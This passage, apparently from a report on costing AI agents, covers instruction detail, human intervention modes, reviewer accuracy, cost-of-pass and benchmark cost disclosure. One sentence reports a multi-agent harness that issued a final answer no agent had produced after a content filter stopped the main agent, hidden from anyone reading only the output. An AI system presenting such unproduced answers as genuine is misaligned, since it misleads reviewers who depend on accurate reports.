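| Interventions | 12 × 10 minutes = 2 hours | 2 × 15 minutes = 0.5 hours |
| Reviewing the output | 3 hours | 6 hours |
| Rework | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| Total | 8 hours | 15.5 hours |

The detailed brief cuts the interventions from twelve to two but almost doubles the human time. It takes longer to write because it has to answer questions that would otherwise come up during the run. The review takes longer because the reviewer has not followed the work, and the rework takes longer because later experiments may depend on an early mistake. If the team could reuse the brief, or if the agent made fewer mistakes, the detailed brief might take less human time overall.

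### What a detailed brief saves

In *ASI-BENCH*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how much agents depend on instructions. They tested 18 combinations of model and harness on a benchmark of 60 research tasks in 11 fields. Each task comes in four versions with the same goal, data and scoring.

In one task, the agent has to predict how a two-dimensional system changes over time. Version B1 gives the governing equation and the procedure for solving it. B2 gives only the type of equation and suitable numerical methods, and B3 gives neither. B4 adds plausible but irrelevant information to B3.

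| Version | Guidance on method | Average score | Tokens per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Full procedure | 50.9 | 4.35 million | 37.8 |
| B2 | Method only | 29.1 | 6.91 million | 49.7 |
| B3 | None | 26.6 | about 5.4 million | about 46 |
| B4 | None, plus irrelevant information | 27.0 | about 5.7 million | about 45 |

Agents used 25% more tokens with no guidance on method than with the full procedure, and 30% more when the task also contained irrelevant information. They used the most tokens, 59% more than with the full procedure, when the task named only the method, yet their average score was just 2.5 points higher than with no guidance. Naming the method did not clearly help the strongest system, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting, which scored 49.6 with the method and 51.6 without, a difference within the normal variation between runs.

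Zhou and colleagues suggest that partial guidance ties the agent to one approach but leaves it to reconstruct the missing details. Agents with no guidance may also have chosen simpler methods or given up sooner, which would make B3's resource use look low. The averages can't separate these explanations.

The near doubling of the average score is a better reason to write the full procedure than the token savings, which alone would rarely cover the cost of writing it. B1 and B3 differ by about 1.1 million tokens. At the illustrative prices used earlier, these would cost about $27 if they were all output and about 50 cents if they were all cache reads, less than most researchers are paid for a few hours.

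The study doesn't report how long the instructions took to write. Building the benchmark took more than 31,000 hours, or over 500 per finished task, but that total includes discarded ideas, several rounds of review and the scoring code. Writing a full procedure also requires knowing in advance which method works, and finding that out can be much of the project in real research.

### Seven levels of human involvement

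A team can also guide an agent during the run. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested how the amount and timing of human input affect the result in *AutoResearchClaw*. Their system writes a research paper in 23 stages, from defining the topic to checking the citations. They ran it on ten machine-learning topics in each of seven modes, which ranged from fully automatic to human approval at every stage. Papers were scored for quality from 1 to 10, and a score of at least 5 counted as acceptance.

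| Mode | Stages with human input | Valid papers | Mean quality | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | None | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Gate-Only | 3: literature screening, experiment design, final quality check | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| Pre-Experiment | 3: literature screening, hypotheses, experiment design | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | 3: result analysis, draft, final quality check | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
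| CoPilot | 6: the stages in Pre-Experiment and Post-Experiment | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Thorough | 8: the boundaries between phases | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Step-by-Step | 23: every stage | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

CoPilot had the best results. The paper reports an acceptance rate of 87.5%, but this excludes the two topics without a valid paper. Counting those as failures gives 70%, still the highest. The same correction lowers Post-Experiment from 50% to 30%, because guidance at the end can't make up for experiments that produced no usable results.

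Early guidance can prevent rework. In one topic, the system had to compare methods of cross-validation, which tests a model on data held back from training. In Full-Auto, all eight methods came out with exactly zero bias, so the results could not answer the research question. The paper still passed the automatic check for invented numbers, because the zeros were real measurements. In CoPilot, the human guidance was to make sure that the methods gave different results. The final paper reported real differences and scored 8 instead of 4.

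The reason Step-by-Step did worse than CoPilot is less clear. It included the same guidance at the same six stages, and most of its other interventions were simple approvals. Liu and colleagues argue that these approvals added noise, but an approval contains no new information, so it is hard to see how it would make a paper worse. Chance may explain part of the gap, since each mode had only one run per topic. In a separate experiment, the researchers ran Full-Auto three times per topic and kept the best paper. These papers had a mean quality of 5.62, higher than Step-by-Step's, although only three of the ten reached the acceptance score.

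The scores may also differ from those a human reviewer would give. In the cross-validation example, they came from the system's own final quality check.

The study didn't measure human time. All the guidance followed a script, and no live researchers took part. The number of interventions is also uncertain. The results table lists 6 for CoPilot and 23 for Step-by-Step, but the text gives 19 and 29. The higher figures may include extra pauses and repeated stages.

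The number of interventions is a poor measure of human time. Suppose that each of the six substantial interventions takes 20 minutes and each simple approval takes one minute. CoPilot would then need 120 minutes and Step-by-Step 137, so Step-by-Step would take only 14% longer despite having almost four times as many interventions. Neither total includes the time to review the finished paper.

### How much output needs review

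A team that can't check everything has to decide which outputs to review. In *READY or Not*, the agents audit patient records, for instance to find out whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each agent gives a verdict and states how confident it is. The team accepts verdicts above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then:

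reliability = c·a + (1 − c)·h

Here c is the share of verdicts that the team accepts without review, a is the accuracy of those verdicts, and h is the accuracy on cases that a person reviewed. The review burden is 1 − c. The researchers used half of the 750 cases to choose each agent's threshold and the other half to test it.

The two systems compared earlier at the 76% target are GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5.

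| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Share of cases reviewed | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accuracy of accepted verdicts | 78% | 84% |
| Estimated reliability | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest reviewer accuracy that would be enough | 80.5% | 67.7% |

The accuracy of accepted verdicts follows from the formula and the other figures, with h set at 90%. Both systems are well above 76% because the researchers added a safety margin and required even the lower end of the statistical uncertainty range to meet the target.

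Sonnet 5 needs less review because its stated confidence is a better guide to its mistakes. When one correct and one incorrect verdict are picked at random, the correct one has the higher confidence about 68% of the time for Sonnet 5 and 60% for GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in 70.9% of cases, but it used only five confidence levels, and the only threshold that met the requirement sent every case to a person.

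If each review took 20 minutes, 1,000 audits would need about 131 hours of review with GPT-5.4 and 99 hours with Sonnet 5. The study measured the share of cases that needed review, but not how long each review took. Cases that an agent is unsure about may be harder and take longer to check than others.

The method needs many similar cases with known answers to set the threshold. A research team could use it for repeated decisions, such as whether an experiment ran correctly, but not for the one main conclusion of a ten-week project.

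### What reviewers miss

The 90% accuracy after review is an assumption that nobody tested on these cases, and other evidence suggests that reviewers can do much worse. In the 36-person experiment mentioned earlier, from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), each participant supervised a coding agent on six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the supplied checks in two. In the other two, it had a silent defect, meaning that it was wrong but passed the checks. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

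Participants failed to fix 43 of the 71 silent defects with recorded outcomes. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants did at least one check beyond the required one in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 of these the checks were generic, such as running the supplied example again. In one task, the agent's code for calculating a customer's balance ignored refunds. The supplied example didn't reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should be zero. Across the 71 cases, participants produced evidence of the defect in 35, recognised it in 30 and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects without a targeted check.

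Longer reviews were associated with better results. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time may have been rework, spent writing and testing the fix. The amount of typing and mouse movement did not predict success. Participants who fixed the defect spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

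Time alone is a poor measure of review quality, since five minutes spent rerunning an example count the same as five minutes spent testing refunds. After participants had seen their results for the first three tasks, they fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. The share of cases with extra checks stayed at about 91%, so the improvement seems to come from better checks, not more frequent ones.

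Reviewers may also become less careful when the agent is usually right. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that immediately followed a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task the agent got right came in between. The second group had six people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

People fixed an average of 39% of the defects that Dissanayake and colleagues planted, but the share ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the average may not apply to other work. The result still shows why a team should measure reviewer accuracy before relying on it. Suppose that 40 of 100 reviewed cases are wrong and reviewers leave the correct ones alone. About 76 cases would be right after review if they fixed 39% of the wrong ones, compared with 90 if they fixed 75%.

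Reviewers may need the run's log as well as its output. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system, a content filter stopped the main agent and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. A reviewer who saw only the answer would not know this.

### Adding review and rework to the agent's time

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, provide a simple way to combine the agent's time with the human time that follows. GDPval is an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks, such as legal documents and financial forecasts. Experts compared each model's work with that of another expert without knowing which was which. The researchers then estimated how long a task would take if an expert first tried the model, reviewed its draft and redid the whole task if the draft was not good enough:

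expected time = M + R + (1 − w)·H

M is the model's working time, R is the expert's review time, and H is the time the expert needs to do the task alone. The win rate, w, is the share of tasks on which graders preferred the model's draft to the expert's work. Replacing each time with its cost in the same formula gives the expected cost.

On average, an expert needed 404 minutes for a task and 109 minutes to review a draft. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%, so the expected time is:

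4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

GPT-5 alone is about 90 times as fast as the expert, but with review and rework the whole process is only 1.12 times as fast. The table shows the same calculation for three older models.

| Model | Win rate | Speed-up, model time only | Speed-up with review and rework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× |
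| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× |

GPT-4o has the largest speed-up when only model time is counted, but using it would take longer than doing the work without it. A model saves time only if w exceeds (M + R)/H, which is about 28% with GPT-5's working time.

Newer models would have higher win rates, but their drafts would still need review. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, calculates that with GPT-5's working time the process could be at most 3.56 times as fast, even if no draft needed rework. If the model took no time, the limit would be 404/109, or about 3.7. Only faster or less frequent review could raise it further.

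The formula may overstate the rework. It assumes that the expert starts again whenever graders preferred the human version. But when other experts rated GPT-5's losing drafts, their most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Many of the other drafts might have needed only small changes or none, so GPT-5's speed-up could be anywhere between 1.12 and 3.56.

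Other assumptions favour the model. *Counting the Bandages* points out that the formula assumes an expert never accepts a bad draft. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that it also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. The formula omits preparation time too, although the tasks came with detailed instructions and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut these to 42% of their length.

The expert could ask the model for new drafts until one is good enough, instead of redoing the work. The expected time is then (M + R)/w, or 291 minutes for GPT-5, which makes the process 1.39 times as fast. The expert would review an average of 2.6 drafts, which would take about 279 of the 291 minutes.

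New attempts take much longer when each one includes days of experiments. The agent would not always have to start over, but returning to an earlier point may not be enough. Restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of Wang and colleagues' 95 failed runs. In another 56, the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or rule again unless someone changed it first. If a ten-week project went wrong as early as these runs typically did, and nobody noticed until the final review, there would be about eight weeks of work to check and possibly repeat.

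## Comparing agents on cost and results together

An agent can often raise its score by trying again. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2024) gives the example of AlphaCode, an earlier system for programming contests. Its accuracy was close to 0% without retries, over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. The last doubling took a thousand times as many attempts, so readers need to know the number of attempts to interpret a score of 30%.

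The call for agent evaluations that control for cost largely goes back to this paper. Its main experiment compared three published agents with much simpler baselines on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Each problem comes with example tests that the agent may run, and a separate set of tests determines the score. Of the published agents, LDB debugs its code step by step, Reflexion writes a critique of each failure before trying again, and LATS explores several versions of the program.

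The "retry" baseline queries GPT-4 again, up to five times, until the code passes the example tests. "Warming" does the same but makes the model's output a little more random on later attempts. "Escalation" starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure. The table shows averages over five runs of the whole benchmark.

| Agent | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
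| GPT-3.5, one attempt | 73.9% | $0.05 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| LDB (GPT-3.5) | 80.2% | $0.63 |
| GPT-4, one attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| LDB (GPT-4 and GPT-3.5) | 91.0% | $2.19 |
| Warming (GPT-4) | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Retry (GPT-4) | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB (GPT-4) | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS (GPT-4) | 88.0% | $134.50 |

LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and was less accurate than a single attempt by GPT-4. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that nobody had shown that planning, reflection or debugging caused the published gains, because the earlier papers had not tested simple retries. They acknowledge that these techniques may help on harder problems. HumanEval is far easier than research, and these models are long out of date, but a research agent that makes many attempts needs the same comparison with retries.

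### The cost–accuracy frontier

The cost–accuracy frontier consists of the cheapest agent and every agent that is more accurate than all the cheaper ones. On a plot with cost on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis, each agent on the frontier is higher than every point to its left.

The frontier in the HumanEval table consists of GPT-3.5, escalation, GPT-4, the two-model version of LDB, warming and the GPT-4 version of LDB. Retry is not on it, because it cost six cents more than warming and was less accurate. Reflexion and LATS are far from it.

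Kapoor and colleagues use a stricter definition of the frontier that also considers mixtures of agents. Suppose a team sends a random 24% of its problems to escalation and the other 76% to warming. The mixture costs $1.93, the same as GPT-4 alone, and its expected accuracy is 0.24 × 85.0% + 0.76 × 93.2% = 91.2%, compared with 89.6% for GPT-4. A single attempt by GPT-4 is therefore not on the stricter frontier. This definition suits a team with thousands of similar problems, but the simple one is better for a team with a single research project, which can't be split this way.

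When agents have similar accuracy, chance can put one of them on the frontier. The GPT-4 version of LDB was 0.1 percentage points more accurate than warming and cost 2.6 times as much, but over five runs LDB's accuracy ranged from 92.1% to 94.5% and warming's from 92.1% to 93.9%. More runs could easily reverse the order and remove LDB from the frontier.

### Fixed spending and fixed score

The frontier rules out some agents, but a team still has to choose among the rest. It can compare their scores at a fixed budget or their costs at a required score. With a limit of $1 for the HumanEval problems, escalation is the best choice. For at least 90% accuracy, the cheapest choice is the two-model version of LDB, at $2.19.

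Each agent in that table has one cost and one score, but many agents can score higher if they spend more. Let s(x) be an agent's score when it can spend up to x. The score at fixed spending X is s(X), and the spending at fixed score S is the smallest x for which s(x) is at least S. The table shows two invented agents.

| Spending per task | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 30% | 15% |
| $10 | 40% | 35% |
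| $100 | 45% | 60% |

At $10 per task, A leads by five points, but at $100, B leads by 15. A is also cheaper for a target of 30%, which it reaches with $1 while B needs more. To reach 50%, B needs between $10 and $100, and A does not reach it with $100. As with deadlines, the choice of budget or target can decide which agent wins, and a published curve lets readers choose their own.

### The cost of one success

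Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, combine cost and success in one number, the expected cost of obtaining a correct solution. Let C be the average cost of an attempt, p its probability of success and V the expected total cost if the team keeps trying until it succeeds. The team always pays for one attempt. With probability 1 − p the attempt fails, and the team is back where it started and expects to pay V again:

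V = C + (1 − p)V

Solving for V gives the cost-of-pass:

V = C / p

An agent's cost-of-pass is its cost per attempt divided by its success rate. If agent A costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 25% of the time, its cost-of-pass is $8. Agent B costs $10 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, so its cost-of-pass is $12.50. A costs less per success, even though it fails more often.

The derivation assumes that attempts are independent and that p stays the same however many have failed. It also assumes that the team can tell whether an attempt succeeded, without error and at no cost. In research, all of these assumptions are often false.

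**Checking costs money.** If each check costs K, the expected cost per success is (C + K)/p. If each check takes $30 of an expert's time, A costs $128 per success and B costs $50, so the ranking reverses. The formula for repeated drafts in the previous section, (M + R)/w, has the same form but uses time instead of money.

**Checks can be wrong.** Suppose the check is free but accepts 10% of wrong answers. In each attempt, A then has a 25% chance of giving a correct answer and a 7.5% chance of a wrong one that passes. The team stops sooner and pays an average of $6.15 instead of $8, but 23% of the answers it accepts are wrong. A poor check therefore makes the agent look cheaper. Escalation had this problem on HumanEval, where code from the cheap models sometimes passed the example tests but failed the final ones.

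**Averaging success rates across tasks can hide the cost of the hard ones.** Suppose that A succeeds 90% of the time on half of its tasks and 10% of the time on the other half. At $2 per attempt, its average success rate of 50% suggests a cost of $4 per success. But a success costs $2.22 on an easy task and $20 on a hard one, for an average of $11.11. Erol and colleagues avoid this error by calculating the cost-of-pass for each problem before averaging.

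**Some tasks are impossible for the agent.** If the probability of success, p, is zero, the cost-of-pass is infinite, and one such task makes the average infinite too. Erol and colleagues keep the average finite by using the cost of a human expert wherever that is lower. A team doesn't know beforehand which tasks are impossible, so it needs a limit on the number of attempts. The table shows 100 tasks at $10 per attempt. Each attempt has a 50% chance of success on 80 of them and no chance on the other 20.

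| Most attempts per task | Total cost | Spent on impossible tasks | Tasks solved | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $200 | 40 | $25 |
| 5 | $2,550 | $1,000 | 77.5 | $33 |
| 20 | $5,600 | $4,000 | 80 | $70 |

If an attempt costs $10 and the overall success rate is 40%, the cost per solved task is $25, but only if the team never retries. If the team allows up to 20 attempts per task instead of five, it solves only a few more tasks and spends most of its money on tasks the agent can't solve.

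A handful of attempts can't show that a task is impossible, either. An agent that succeeds one time in ten has a 59% chance of failing five times in a row. An evaluation that recorded those five failures would put the cost per success at infinity, when the true expected cost is ten times the cost of one attempt.

### The frontier on nine benchmarks

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) applied the frontier on a much larger scale, testing nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each on average.

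The most expensive agent was on the frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks. In the other eight, a cheaper agent was at least as accurate. A higher reasoning setting left accuracy unchanged or reduced it in 21 of 36 comparisons. Retries can raise a score almost without limit when a check is available, but other ways of spending more may not raise it at all.

The rankings are out of date because newer models have replaced the ones in the study. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on the frontier most often, in seven benchmarks, but it was also one of the cheapest models, which made the frontier easier to reach. An agent with few cheaper alternatives needs only a modest score to be on the frontier, and that score may be too low to be useful.

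Measuring tokens instead of dollars also changed the frontier. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the dollar frontier for one of the eight benchmarks it was tested on and on the token frontier for three. It cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, while GPT-5 cost $1.25 and $10. With half as many tokens as GPT-5, Opus would still have cost about four to six times as much.

The harness also matters, though its effect is hard to isolate. On a web-navigation benchmark, one combination of harness and model cost $171 and another cost $1,577, yet their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Kapoor and colleagues present this as an effect of the harness, but the cheaper run used GPT-5 and the other used Claude Sonnet 4, so the model may account for part of the difference.

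### Cost and results in research tasks

*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compares costs and results for agents that carry out whole studies. Each task takes a question from a published machine-learning paper and withholds the paper's method and findings. The agent must design and run experiments and state a conclusion. Its F1 score, from 0 to 100, combines the share of its claims that match the paper's findings with the share of those findings that it recovered. The main comparison has 30 tasks, with three runs of each.

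| Agent | Average score | Total cost | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands (o4-mini) | 31.9 | $8.90 | $0.59 |
| OpenHands (GPT-5) | 37.9 | $10.74 | $0.72 |
| Codex (GPT-5) | 41.9 | $2.21 | $0.15 |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 46.7 | $12.67 | $0.84 |

Codex and Claude Code are on the frontier, but OpenHands is not with either model, because Codex scored higher and cost less. Codex and one version of OpenHands both used GPT-5, so most of the fivefold difference in their costs probably comes from the harness. Codex took fewer actions and used fewer tokens.

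Claude Code scored 4.8 points more than Codex and cost 5.7 times as much, but its lead may be due to chance. In the published task scores, each agent is ahead on 15 of the 30 tasks. The average difference has a standard error of about 4.3 points, so Codex could well come first on another set of 30 tasks, which would make it the only agent on the frontier.

The costs are uncertain too. Codex recorded only its total token count, so the researchers assumed three input tokens for every output token. At the GPT-5 prices above, $2.21 corresponds to about 640,000 tokens. If all of these were output, they would cost $6.40, still less than the cost of any other agent. But the recorded total may leave out cached input, in which case the true cost would be higher.

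The paper describes the costs as covering all 30 tasks, but dividing each total by the average cost per task gives about 15 tasks. If all four totals cover the same 15 or so tasks, the comparison between agents still holds, but running the full benchmark would cost about twice the total in the table.

None of the figures includes the cost of the GPUs. The agents worked on a machine with eight Nvidia A100s, and most runs finished within an hour. Even at $1 per GPU-hour, using one GPU for an hour would cost more than the average model usage of any agent in the table. Including GPU costs might therefore change the frontier considerably, especially if some agents used the GPUs for longer than others.

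Cost-of-pass isn't suitable here because most conclusions were partly right, so a score of 46.7 doesn't mean that the agent solved 46.7% of the tasks. A team could run Codex five times for the price of one run of Claude Code. Codex's scores varied a lot between runs, so the best of the five might be much better than the average. But for a new research question, the team has no published answer it can use to identify the best run.

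*AstaBench* (2025), from the nonprofit AI research institute Ai2, covers a wider range of scientific work, with more than 2,400 problems in literature search, coding, data analysis and complete research projects. By August 2025, Ai2 had tested 57 agents, 18 of which could attempt every type of problem. Ai2's own agent, Asta v0, scored highest, with 53.0%. GPT-5 in a simple general-purpose harness came second, with 43.3%.

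At the cheap end of the frontier, a small difference in cost came with a large difference in score. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 20% at $0.03 per problem, and GPT-5 mini scored 31% at $0.04. Here too, an agent with cheaper tokens could cost more per problem. OpenAI's o3 cost six to ten times as much per token as a Gemini Flash model, but the Gemini agent often got stuck in loops and scored half as well. It also cost four times as much per problem, which implies that it used roughly 24 to 40 times as many tokens.

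The wording of a task can also change the cost. In October 2025, Ai2 revised the instructions for two kinds of literature search to describe the scoring more fairly. The revision roughly doubled general-purpose agents' costs on these tasks, so comparing costs from before and after the change would be misleading.

The cost per problem also leaves out the work of building the agent. Ai2 acknowledges that Asta v0 took much more engineering than a general-purpose agent. In their 2024 paper, Kapoor and colleagues treat such work as a fixed cost and spread it over all later uses. They tuned a question-answering agent to use shorter prompts, which cut its running cost by 53% with one model at similar accuracy. The savings covered the cost of tuning after 1,350 tasks. A team planning a single research project can spread the fixed cost over only one use.

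### How the token budget changes a score

Many benchmarks stop an agent after a set number of tokens. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much this limit affects the score. The researchers, most of them at UK AISI, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks. The models could submit up to 999 answers in each run, and in half of the runs the software reported after every answer whether it was correct.

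| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software changes) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

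The gains on the first two benchmarks are large but vary greatly between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. HealthBench scores hardly changed with over 600 times as many tokens, so a low limit does not always hide ability. The TerminalBench gain depends on which token limit is treated as usual, because published limits range from about 930,000 to 7.3 million tokens. The table uses the upper end, and using the lower end would show a larger gain.

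These scores assume a perfect way to check answers, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, even when the model had no way of knowing which one. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer, the success rate fell on most benchmarks. The higher scores are realistic for code with good tests or for machine-checked proofs, but less realistic for a research conclusion that only an expert can judge.

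The study also shows that repeated attempts within a run are far from independent. The software ended a run when a model gave three equivalent answers in a row. On SWE-Bench Pro, this happened in 31% of the runs with feedback, even though the model had been told each time that its answer was wrong. Only 0.3% of those runs used up their tokens. These models had stopped producing new answers, whereas the cost-of-pass formula would predict that a larger budget eventually leads to success.

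McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones, each started from scratch, using the same total token budget. With ten attempts, the share of Humanity's Last Exam questions with at least one correct answer rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, it rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and it fell for three of the newer models because each attempt had too few tokens to finish. Two evaluations with the same token budget may therefore produce different scores if they divide it differently.

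UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this and related work, shows most clearly how the token budget affects comparisons between models. It reports time horizons for cybersecurity tasks at an 80% success rate, which is stricter than METR's usual 50%. One recent model had a horizon of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about four hours with 50 million.

Newer models gained more from the larger token budget than older ones, so the gap between them widened. Two models can therefore look almost equal under a low limit even when one is far ahead under a higher limit. For models released over the previous year, measured progress was about 60% faster with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. However, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of individual tasks.

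A fixed token limit affects long tasks most. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows as a power of the time a skilled person would take, with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. One simulated cyberattack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. The data come only from cybersecurity and software tasks, but if research follows the same pattern, a token limit that is generous for a one-hour task could make a month-long project impossible.

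McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at the same budget over a wide range of budgets. That budget can be set in tokens or dollars. Ten million uncached input tokens cost $150 with Claude Opus 4.1 and $12.50 with GPT-5, so a comparison at equal tokens would spend 12 times as much on Claude Opus 4.1. Equal token budgets help show how well models use their tokens, but a buyer would learn more from a comparison at equal cost.

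### When prices change

The main objection to dollar figures is that they soon go out of date. The price of o3, for example, fell by 80% after its release. An agent that was too expensive when researchers drew the frontier may be a bargain a few months later.

In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues accept this objection for research on how to build better models, which needs measurements that stay the same over time. They reject it for people choosing an agent, who need to know what it costs now. They propose publishing input and output token counts along with the dollar cost, so that anyone can recalculate the cost at current prices. Ai2 does this for AstaBench by keeping every agent's usage logs and applying one price list to all agents, including those it tested long ago.

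Suppose one agent scores 50% and costs $4 per task, while another scores 48% and costs $10. The second agent is not on the frontier. If its provider cuts prices by 80%, its cost falls to $2 and both agents are on the frontier. Evaluators can work this out without rerunning the benchmark.

Costs can be recalculated at new prices only if the logs record input, cached input and output tokens separately, because their prices can change by different amounts. A single token total, like the one for Codex in *FIRE-Bench*, isn't enough. Cost ratios between agents remain stable only if all the prices change by the same factor, although Kapoor and colleagues expected the ratios between their GPT-4 agents to remain stable when prices changed. Between two of the GPT-4 versions they tested, the input price fell by two-thirds and the output price by half. LATS cost 93 times as much as warming with the older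 version and 55 times as much with the newer one, although the two versions may also have used different numbers of tokens.

New prices also change how people use an agent. If tokens cost a fifth as much, a team with the same budget can allow five times as many. The agent would then score higher on some tasks, but the old logs can't show by how much if the original runs stopped at a lower token limit. Runs with a generous limit are more useful because their logs also give an approximate score at any lower limit.

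For research agents, the logs also need to include GPU-hours and human time, which are priced separately. If a project uses $100 of tokens and $300 of GPU time, an 80% cut in token prices lowers the total by only 20%, from $400 to $320.

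## Why benchmarks omit these costs and how they could report them

Readers can't recalculate an agent's cost at new prices if the original evaluation omitted its token counts, GPU-hours and human time. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) examines how common such omissions are. Moghadasi and Ghaderi began the study after comparing two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. After an afternoon of reading, they still didn't know which report to cite.

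### What twelve benchmark papers disclose

The audit covers twelve well-known benchmark papers. Eight of the benchmarks test agents on tasks such as repairing software or using websites, and four are older tests in which a model answers each question once. A single auditor read each paper and its public code repository and scored five fields. A field scores 1 if the information is present, 0.5 if it is partly present, and 0 if it is absent. A paper's overall score is the unweighted mean of the fields that apply.

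| Field | Information required | Mean, eight agent papers | Mean, four older tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, choice of tasks, grading software | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | Tools, instructions, stopping rule, software environment | 0.44 | – |
| Inference settings | Model, sampling method, number of attempts, date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, tool calls, time, dollars | 0.00 | 0.50 |
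| Failures | Number of failures of each type | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

Cost is the only field in which all eight agent papers scored zero. Excluding cost, their mean score is still only 0.47, so other information is often missing too.

The zero is too low for at least one paper. For two of the eight, the auditor used the abstract and the repository's introductory page because the web version of the full text failed to load. One of these was *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's benchmark of 75 machine-learning competitions. *MLE-bench* reports in its limitations section that the best agent used an average of 127.5 million input tokens and 15.0 million output tokens for one pass through the benchmark, and that a full-length pass takes 1,800 GPU-hours. The audit's written rules give full marks for token counts alone. Correcting this score raises the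 agent papers' mean for cost from 0 to 0.125 and their overall mean from 0.38 to 0.40.

The cost scores for the older tests are also questionable. The paper on the programming test MBPP got full marks because it reports training compute and carbon emissions. The SWE-bench paper also reports training compute, 20 hours on four GPUs, but got zero because it omits the cost of running the models on the benchmark. The gap between 0.00 and 0.50 therefore comes partly from inconsistent scoring.

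Moghadasi and Ghaderi call their audit a pilot and estimate that a representative audit would need 50 to 100 papers and a second auditor. The agent papers in their sample date from 2023 and 2024, and reporting has since improved in some places.

### Costs in the appendix

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard and AstaBench show cost next to accuracy, and several research benchmarks from 2026 report it in an appendix. *RLE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can do the work of a robotics engineer, has one of the most complete cost tables. It lists dollars, hours, input tokens, cached tokens, output tokens and failed runs for nine of the 11 systems tested. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 73.4, and its 51 tasks cost $3,899. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 38.9 for $39.

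The table gives GPT-6 Astra's mean cost as $39.00, but dividing its total cost by the 51 tasks gives $76. The published mean weights the groups of tasks in the same way as the benchmark's overall score, so multiplying it by 51 gives only about half the real total. The table omits the other two systems, whose token counts and total costs are missing because their harnesses were incompatible with the evaluation software.

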